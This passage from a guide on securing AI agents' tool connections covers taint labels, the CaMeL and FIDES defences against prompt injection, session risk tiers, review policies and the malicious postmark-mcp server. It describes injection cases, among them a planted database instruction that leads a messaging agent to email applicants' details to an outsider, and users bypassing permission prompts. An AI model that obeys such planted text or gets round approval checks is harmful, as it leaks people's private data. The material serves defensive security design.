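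The labels also prevent the mistake with the sales figures. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may read a reply based on both ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so the software will not send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would be a permitted reader, and the software could send the reply automatically.

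The same method would have stopped the GitHub leak, since a rule can block a session from posting publicly once it has read both an untrusted issue and a private repository. The rule would not interrupt an agent that works only on public repositories or only on private ones.

Clever wording cannot change the check's result, because the software doesn't use the model to judge whether a text looks malicious. But the check is only as reliable as its labels. GitHub's MCP server can now label files and issues from private repositories as trusted, although a private repository might contain text pasted from a customer's email. Labels also have to carry over when the agent summarises a long conversation. Shah and Kathrotia note that one untrusted item can cause a whole summary to be labelled untrusted, and suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

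### CaMeL and FIDES

Simple taint tracking soon becomes restrictive, because once the agent has read one email from a stranger, it can do very little without approval. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, address this by hiding untrusted text from the model that decides what to do.

In CaMeL, a planning model sees the user's request but none of the content that tools return, and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts what the program needs, such as a date. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the software running the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both before every tool call. An instruction planted in the untrusted content can therefore produce a wrong date, but it cannot add a step that emails the customer list.

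The drawback is that the plan cannot respond freely to what the agent finds. If a user says "do the tasks in this email", the planner has to write the program without seeing the tasks. FIDES, from Microsoft, is more flexible. It replaces untrusted text with a placeholder, which the planner may open if it accepts tighter limits afterwards. FIDES can also have a second model answer a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A planted instruction can make the answer wrong, but a "yes" or "no" is too short to carry new instructions to the planner.

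Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted instructions. The first results column below counts successful attacks, leaving out those the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The others give the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) |
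|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The label checks provide the security, since they stopped every attack even with the basic agent. Hiding untrusted text recovers some of the usefulness lost to these checks, except in travel. Some of the remaining failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Others occurred because the model mishandled placeholders. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, and today's models would probably do better still.

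The zeros may not hold in practice, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, and a company cannot know in advance which fields an attacker will choose. FIDES also doesn't stop a planted instruction from spoiling a summary, or an observer from learning something from the order of the agent's tool calls.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%.

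### What later work found

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that this loss makes the systems look worse than they are. The earlier tests compared a protected agent that got no human help with an unprotected agent that could do anything. In practice, many unprotected agents stop to ask for approval, so a fairer test counts the approvals. On AgentDojo, basic label checks cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Prudentia, a new agent that takes the rules into account when it plans, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

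Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate calls. This requires less of the user's attention, but if they overlook a planted instruction in the email, they have approved everything it leads to. Vouching is therefore better suited to short documents, in sessions without Tier 3 operations.

Protection can also fail when one agent hands work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which CaMeL protected each of three agents separately. A coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and put a summary of them into its request to a messaging agent. The request also included an instruction that the researchers had planted in the database. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed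 the applicants' details to an outside address.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across a larger set of tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to zero matters because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as the messaging example shows. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL reduced task success, though only modestly for the strongest models.

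Taint tracking is starting to reach products. According to Microsoft, GitHub's MCP server can attach labels if the user turns the feature on, GitHub's command-line agent has experimental support for some of that server's tools, and developers can use FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework. A company whose tools don't supply labels can use a cruder version, in which its software detects when a session has read any outside content and from then on holds every outgoing message for approval.

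### Rating a session

A session needs its own tier, which the coffee company can work out before connecting the tools:

1. List every operation the agent can use in the session, including built-in tools and saved memory.
2. Note which operations read private data, which bring in text that an outsider could have written, and which can send or change something.
3. Imagine that the agent follows the worst instruction that could plausibly reach it, or makes an equally bad mistake, using all the operations together. Estimate the unrecovered loss.
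4. Give the session the tier of that loss or the tier of its highest operation, whichever is higher.

If the session's tier is higher than that of any operation in it, the company should remove an ability. If it can't, it should apply the higher tier's controls to the call that would complete the harm, which is usually the outgoing one. For the coffee company, this gives:

| Connections in one session | Worst plausible result | Session tier | Safe to share? |
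|---|---|---|---|
| Staff calendar, weather, email drafts | A wrong date in a draft | 1 | Yes |
| Incoming email, customer records, email drafts | Another customer's details in a draft | 1 | Yes, if a person checks each draft before sending it |
| Incoming email, one customer's record, replies to that customer | A false promise to that customer | 2 | Yes |
| Incoming email, all customer records, email to anyone | Many customers' details go to a stranger | 3 | No |
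| Customer records, website deployment | The records appear on the public website | 3 | No |
| Incoming invoices, payments to new suppliers | $8,000 goes to a fraudster | 3 | No |
| Production storage deletion, any other connection | The agent erases the order database | 3 | No |

The first row assumes that the weather tool accepts only town names from a fixed list. If it accepted any text, the agent could include a private appointment in its query to the weather company. In the third row, software outside the model should choose the record and the reply address. Then, even if someone forged an email from Dana, the agent would only send Dana's own details to Dana.

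Sessions in the first two rows can also edit records, because staff can reverse the edits. But text that the agent copies from an email into a record is still untrusted when another session reads it, so it should go into a separate field that the software labels as untrusted. For invoices, one session can read the document and enter the amount and account in a form. After the two reviewers have made their checks, another session that never receives the email makes the payment.

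Adding an unrestricted code tool to any of these sessions could raise that session to Tier 3, because the tool may reach credentials and files that the table doesn't list. Adding the same tool to the first two sessions doesn't change their tier if it runs in a sandbox with no network access, no stored credentials and only copies of the task's files.

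## Should every tool get the same policy, or a review by tier?

A company can avoid rating operations and sessions by applying one policy to every tool. Under a strict policy, reviewers spend hours on weather lookups and employees look for ways around the rules. A loose policy means that a tool that can erase production storage gets no more review than a weather lookup.

### Where uniform policies come from

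Password rules show that a policy's strictness may have little to do with the risk. Florencio and Herley's *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* compared the rules of 75 websites, some of which accepted simple six-character passwords while others made complex demands. Strictness did not correlate with a site's size, its number of users, the value of what it protected or how often attackers tried to get in, and some of the largest and most attacked sites allowed relatively weak passwords. Sites that carried advertising, or whose users could go elsewhere, tended to have looser rules. Florencio and Herley conclude that the strictest sites were better insulated from the consequences of annoying people, not in greater danger. A company's security team is similarly insulated because employees can't switch to a different one.

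Copying also protects whoever writes the policy. In *Possible reason why password usage rules are such a mess*, Gutmann (2020) replies to a colleague who had said that a manager who copies everyone else's rule can point to "best practices" if something goes wrong, while one who departs from it takes the blame. Gutmann recalls a meeting of government security managers who all agreed that forced password changes were a bad idea. This is only an anecdote, but Princeton University's *Password Policies* offers a related hypothesis, that outdated rules survive because websites have to pass security audits.

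A company may apply the same policy to every agent tool by reusing a checklist written for ordinary software, sending the same long questionnaire to a payroll provider and a weather service, or keeping the application's default. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, most applications treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it and make no further distinctions. A company's own server and a stranger's download therefore get the same treatment.

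ASD's ACSC illustrates the risk of a loose default with an invented scenario. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

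### Workarounds in Claude Code

Strict policies can end up equally loose when people get tired of them. Anthropic published these figures on how Claude Code's users dealt with permission prompts, as of June 2026:

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had at some point bypassed permission checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
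| Started with permission checks off | 25% of interactive sessions |

The first figure was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed everything. In the second, about 24% of all users had.

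Some of this behaviour is sensible. A user who stops the prompts for a code formatter is separating harmless actions from dangerous ones, as tiers do. The 62% includes users who did this with a single click. Some of the sessions without checks may have run on isolated machines that held nothing valuable. The broad rules are more worrying, because a user who only wants to run one harmless Python script may exempt every script the agent could write.

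Anthropic published these figures to support its automatic reviewer, but it took them from settings and usage, so they don't depend on what users remember or admit. They don't measure how much harm the workarounds caused. Anthropic also says that before the software company Gusto adopted auto mode, prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks altogether.

Engineers at Nuro, the self-driving company, had the same problem. They hated the constant approval prompts, but the company considered skipping all checks too dangerous. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, told Vorwerck about building a prototype with a crude form of tiering. It sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. Zhou dropped the prototype when auto mode came out.

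### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) helps explain these workarounds. The researchers interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. A key factor was how much of a burden compliance would be for the employee personally, and what the employee would gain from it. The paper argues that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance falls off. An organisation should therefore treat its employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget and use it where compliance matters most.

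Seventeen interviews can't measure the size of such a budget or show that it works the same way everywhere. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also points to a perceived conflict between security and productive work as a reason for breaking the rules. The Claude Code figures and the fall in testers' attention after many prompts both fit the theory, but neither shows how the same person's compliance changed as the demands grew.

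### Herley's cost argument

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are often making a reasonable choice. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, an average of six minutes per user. A precaution that takes each user more than about one second a day therefore wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. This is the break-even reasoning used for approval gates, applied to a whole population's time.

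Herley applied this to the advice that people should study web addresses to spot phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Phishing cost Americans an estimated $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million people online. If each of them had spent a minute a day studying web addresses, their time would have been worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the direct losses.

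Direct losses leave out the time victims spend sorting out the fraud, so Herley also compared the two in minutes. Each year 0.37% of users fell for phishing, and if each victim spent ten hours dealing with it, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user. A minute a day adds up to 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much. Herley argues that "In trying to defend everything we end up defending nothing," and concludes that experts should rank their advice and drop what no longer helps.

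The same calculation applies to approval prompts. If each of the coffee company's twelve employees spends a minute a day approving calendar lookups, that adds up to 50 hours over 250 working days. To be worthwhile, the prompts would have to prevent more than 50 hours' worth of harm a year, which is hard to imagine for calendar lookups. If the company deletes production storage once a month, a careful half-hour check before each deletion takes six hours a year and protects data worth $200,000.

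Herley's argument is weaker for rare disasters. It averages losses over a whole population, and US banks reimbursed most victims of online fraud, but a small company that loses its only customer database bears the whole loss. Herley warns against judging precautions by the worst case, because when 0.37% of people become victims, the worst case is 270 times the average harm. The tiers start from the worst plausible result, so they need the break-even calculation as a second step to show whether a control is worth its cost. They also need a strict definition of serious harm, because if most operations end up in Tier 3, employees will face the same long list of urgent warnings that Herley says they ignore.

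### The case for one policy

Tiers depend on ratings that can be wrong. A hurried reviewer could easily have put PocketOS's domain token or Prisma's "migrate diff" command in Tier 1. In Sufi's second look at 148 tool ratings, almost half moved to a higher class. A strict policy for every tool would apply the same controls even to tools that had been underrated.

People can also manipulate ratings. A team that wants to launch on Friday has a reason to describe its tool as read-only if that avoids a two-week review. Under a uniform policy, the description makes no difference. A uniform policy is also easier to audit, because an auditor can use a list to check that all 100 connections have been reviewed, while checking 100 ratings takes an expert who understands each tool.

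A uniform policy also works better when tools change. A tool can gain new operations, or someone can connect it to another tool that makes it dangerous, without its risk rating being updated. In the purchasing scenario from ASD's ACSC, the attacker got in through the low-risk tool. If an attacker can get in through any tool, giving some tools a lighter check seems reckless.

These are good arguments, and they may be decisive for a company with five connections, because reviewing all five thoroughly takes less effort than designing tiers. They may also be decisive for a company whose tools are nearly all dangerous, such as one that uses agents only to manage live servers.

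In a company with many varied connections, though, a strict uniform policy protects against wrong ratings only if reviewers stay attentive and employees follow the rules. The Claude Code figures suggest many won't. A rule that half the users have switched off is also harder to audit than it looks, because the written policy no longer describes what happens. A policy that requires only an initial review goes out of date just as a rating does.

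### A floor for everything

The arguments for uniformity are most convincing for controls that cost almost nothing, because applying those to a harmless tool wastes little. This suggests a compromise in which every connection gets the same cheap minimum and stronger controls depend on the tier. The minimum has four parts:

- An inventory lists each connection with its publisher, version, operations and credential.
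- A named owner answers for the connection and switches it off when nobody needs it.
- A basic log records every call.
- No connection uses a shared administrator key.

ASD's ACSC similarly combines baseline controls with tiers. It recommends a trusted registry of outside components, a list of approved tools and versions, readable logs of tool use and minimal privileges for every agent. It then asks organisations to classify actions and choose safeguards to match.

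Besides automatic reviewers, the companies Vorwerck interviewed have minimum controls. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. Gusto sends its MCP traffic through a proxy, a program that inspects the agents' calls to tools. Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, relies on usage data to see what their agents are doing.

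Earlier incidents give a rough test of how much the floor could achieve:

| Incident | What the floor could have done | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Ruled out a token for the whole account | Immediate deletion, and backups stored with the data |
| Prisma database wipe | Recorded the command and the database address | The wipe itself |
| Drift token theft | Listed the connections to cut off | Tokens that could export every customer record |
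| GitHub demonstration | Shown what the agent read and published | One session with access to public and private repositories |

The first row holds only if the inventory includes stored credentials, because a list of installed tools would have missed PocketOS's forgotten token. In the other rows, the floor mostly helps people respond to an incident. Preventing one usually takes a narrower credential, a delay or a gate, and these controls are burdensome enough that they should be applied by tier.

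### A tiered review, step by step

Software companies have used tiered reviews for years to check new features. Slack, which makes workplace chat software, describes its version in *Moving Fast and Securing Things*, which notes that security and ease of deployment tend to conflict. Slack's free tool, goSDL, starts with a few questions for a first risk assessment and gives developers checklists to work through, according to SecurityWeek's *Slack Releases Open Source Secure Development Lifecycle Tool*. Semgrep's *Appsec Development* describes a security team that borrowed the format after engineers became annoyed at having to analyse threats to low-risk features.

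GitLab's *Security Review Framework* screens projects in two steps. A product team first answers triage questions. If the answers raise no concerns, the team gets written guidance and proceeds on its own. Otherwise, it fills in a longer questionnaire that produces a risk score. Projects with a critical or high score go to the security team, while teams whose projects score medium or low also proceed on their own with written guidance.

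SecurityWeek says that Slack meant goSDL for the middle or end of a project. That is too late for a tool connection, because an agent can do harm as soon as it has the credential. A review for tool connections could work like this:

1. Before connecting the tool, its owner answers five questions. Does it do anything besides read public information? Can it contact or affect anyone outside the company? Can it delete data, spend money or give someone access? Can it run code or load other tools? Is there any change that the company could not undo by itself?
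2. "Don't know" counts as yes. A reviewer compares the answers with the permissions in the provider's documentation, so a team can't get the fast path simply by calling its tool read-only.
3. If the answer to the last four questions is no, the connection takes the fast path for Tiers 0 and 1. The owner checks who publishes the tool, adds it to the inventory, fixes its version, sets up the narrowest practical credential and turns on the log.
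4. If any of those answers is yes, the connection gets a full review. A reviewer maps its reach, rates each operation, tests whether undo works, and chooses the credentials, gates and alerts. The reviewer also rates the sessions in which the agent will use it.
5. A tool that nobody has rated gets no credential and runs only in a sandbox without network access. If the company needs it sooner, a person approves every call, and payments, deletions and access changes stay off.

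The questions send a whole connection down one path, but each operation still gets its own tier.

The default in step 5 should last no more than two weeks. By then, the owner should either get the tool rated or disconnect it. Leaving a tool unrated for months, with a prompt on every call, recreates the strict policy that people work around.

Trust in the publisher can also shorten a review. The Model Context Protocol Blog suggests that a company can base decisions on labels from its own server if that server is behind its own login, though the reviewer still has to check the credential.

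### The hours for 100 connections

Suppose a larger company has 100 connections, of which 70 qualify for the fast path and 30 need a full review. The intake questions take 15 minutes, the fast path takes 30 minutes and a full review takes six hours. The company also fully reviews seven randomly chosen fast-path connections to catch wrong ratings. All these figures are assumptions.

| Task | Hours under uniform full review | Hours under review by tier |
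|---|---|---|
| Intake questions for 100 connections | 0 | 25 |
| Fast path for 70 connections | 0 | 35 |
| Full review | 600 (100 connections) | 180 (30 connections) |
| Random check of seven fast-path connections | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 600 | 282 |

Reviewing by tier saves 318 hours, or 53%. Giving every tool a 30-minute review would take only 50 hours, but the connection that can erase the order database would get as little review time as the weather lookup.

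The time saved depends mainly on how many connections need a full review. In Stein's census, tools for taking action accounted for 65% of usage in early 2026. If 65 of the 100 connections needed a full review, the tiered process would take about 454 hours, a saving of 24%. It would save time until about 95 of the 100 needed one.

Tiering is worthwhile only if the hours it saves are worth more than the harm from wrong ratings. At $60 an hour, 318 hours are worth $19,080. If a wrong rating could lead to a $200,000 loss, tiering must raise the chance of that loss by less than about 9.5 percentage points. A company that doubts its raters could reasonably decide the saving isn't worth the risk.

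But few companies can add 318 hours to meet a policy. If the security team has only 282 hours, a uniform review gives each connection 2.8 hours, less than half of what a dangerous one needs. The best reason to prefer tiers is that when hours are fixed, time spent on harmless tools comes out of the reviews of dangerous ones.

### What should trigger a new review

A rating applies to the tool as it was on the day of the review, and a small change to the tool can make the rating wrong. One example is postmark-mcp, which security researchers described as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses' software, had an MCP server on GitHub that let an agent send email through its service. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer with no connection to Postmark uploaded a copy called postmark-mcp to npm, a public library of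 JavaScript code, on 15 September 2025.

The first 15 versions did only what they were supposed to do. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. Koi Security, whose software had flagged the change, asked the developer for an explanation and got none. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but copies that people had already installed could keep forwarding email.

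Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. Koi Security assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were sent to the developer each day. It calls these figures guesses, and it sells a product that blocks such packages. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. By its dates, this tool turned malicious after two days, though Koi Security also warns of tools that stay legitimate for months first.

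Most of the controls described so far would have missed the change. The agent called the same operation with the same inputs, and the server added the blind copy afterwards. A reviewer at an approval gate would have seen the right address and text, and the agent's own log would have looked normal. The extra recipient would have appeared only in the email provider's records, which is where Koi Security tells victims to look. A policy of reviewing a tool again when its operations change or its scopes widen would not have led to a review, because both stayed the same.

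Two simple precautions would have helped, the first of which is to check the publisher. Postmark says it had not published its MCP server on npm at the time, so a user who looked for the package in Postmark's documentation would not have found it. ASD's ACSC warns of this trick, known as squatting, in which someone publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name.

The other precaution is to keep the tool on a fixed version and wait before accepting an update. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi Security's report to 25 September, and a public database of malicious packages listed the package the next day (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). A company that had installed a clean version and waited two weeks before updating would have seen the warning before it updated. Waiting works only because someone else installs or examines the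 update first. It also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need a quicker check.

Legitimate updates can also change a tool's rating. Postmark's genuine server began with four tools, and only the one for sending email had much effect. Postmark reports that the server had 24 about a year later. According to its summary of the release, the new tools can send batches of email, delete templates and create webhooks, which automatically send event data to a chosen web address. Postmark labelled all 24 tools and lets companies restrict the addresses that webhooks may use. Even so, a company that had approved "the Postmark connection" as a product would have approved 20 tools it had never examined.

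Five kinds of change should therefore trigger a new review:

| Change | Why it matters | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New operations | The connection can do things that nobody has rated | The new operations |
| Wider scopes or a new credential | The reach grows even if the tools stay the same | The map of what the connection can affect |
| An update to the tool | The same operation may behave differently | The publisher, and the changes in the code |
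| A new model | The agent may make different mistakes or resist attacks less well | The tests of gates and automatic reviewers |
| A new combination of tools | Harmless operations may become dangerous together | The session's tier |

A new model doesn't change what a credential permits, so the tiers can stay as they are. But tests of the old model may no longer apply. ASD's ACSC advises evaluating agents under changing conditions, including changes in model, tools and access.

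These reviews can be short because they cover only what changed. Software can compare a server's current list of tools with the list in the inventory and block new ones until the owner has rated them. For a Tier 0 tool, an automatic check of the publisher and version is probably enough. For a tool that sends email, someone should read the changed code, which would have been one line in version 1.0.16.

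### How to tell whether the tiers are right

Few incidents in the lower tiers could mean the ratings are good or that nothing has gone wrong yet. The random checks give better evidence. If full reviews of seven fast-path connections find no mistakes, up to about a third of the 70 could still have the wrong tier (at 95% confidence). After 30 clean checks, that upper limit falls to about 10%. The company should combine the results of several rounds before relaxing anything. One serious mistake is enough reason to look for similar ones, because the same misleading question may have affected other tools.

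It also helps to have two people rate the same 20 operations separately. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague. If one of them works for the team that wants the tool and consistently gives lower ratings, the problem is more likely to be incentives.

Workarounds can be a sign that the controls are too strict. The company can count workarounds such as broad exemption rules, sessions with checks turned off and connections missing from the inventory. ASD's ACSC recommends regularly comparing the agent registry with the agents that are running, and the same comparison works for tools. If many unregistered tools would have qualified for the fast path, the fast path is probably too slow.

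The number of blocked actions is harder to interpret. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal by auto mode. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is effective, but many of those refusals could be false alarms. Someone has to read a sample of them and judge how many were right. If a gate never refuses anything, the fake requests described earlier can show whether its reviewers are inattentive or have nothing to stop.

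Finally, the company can record each incident's unrecovered loss next to the tier of the operation that caused it. A $12,000 loss from a Tier 1 operation means that the rating was wrong or that something changed without triggering a review. If a Tier 2 operation has run for a year and its worst mistakes took a minute to fix, the company can consider moving it to Tier 1, provided that reassessing the worst plausible call supports the change.
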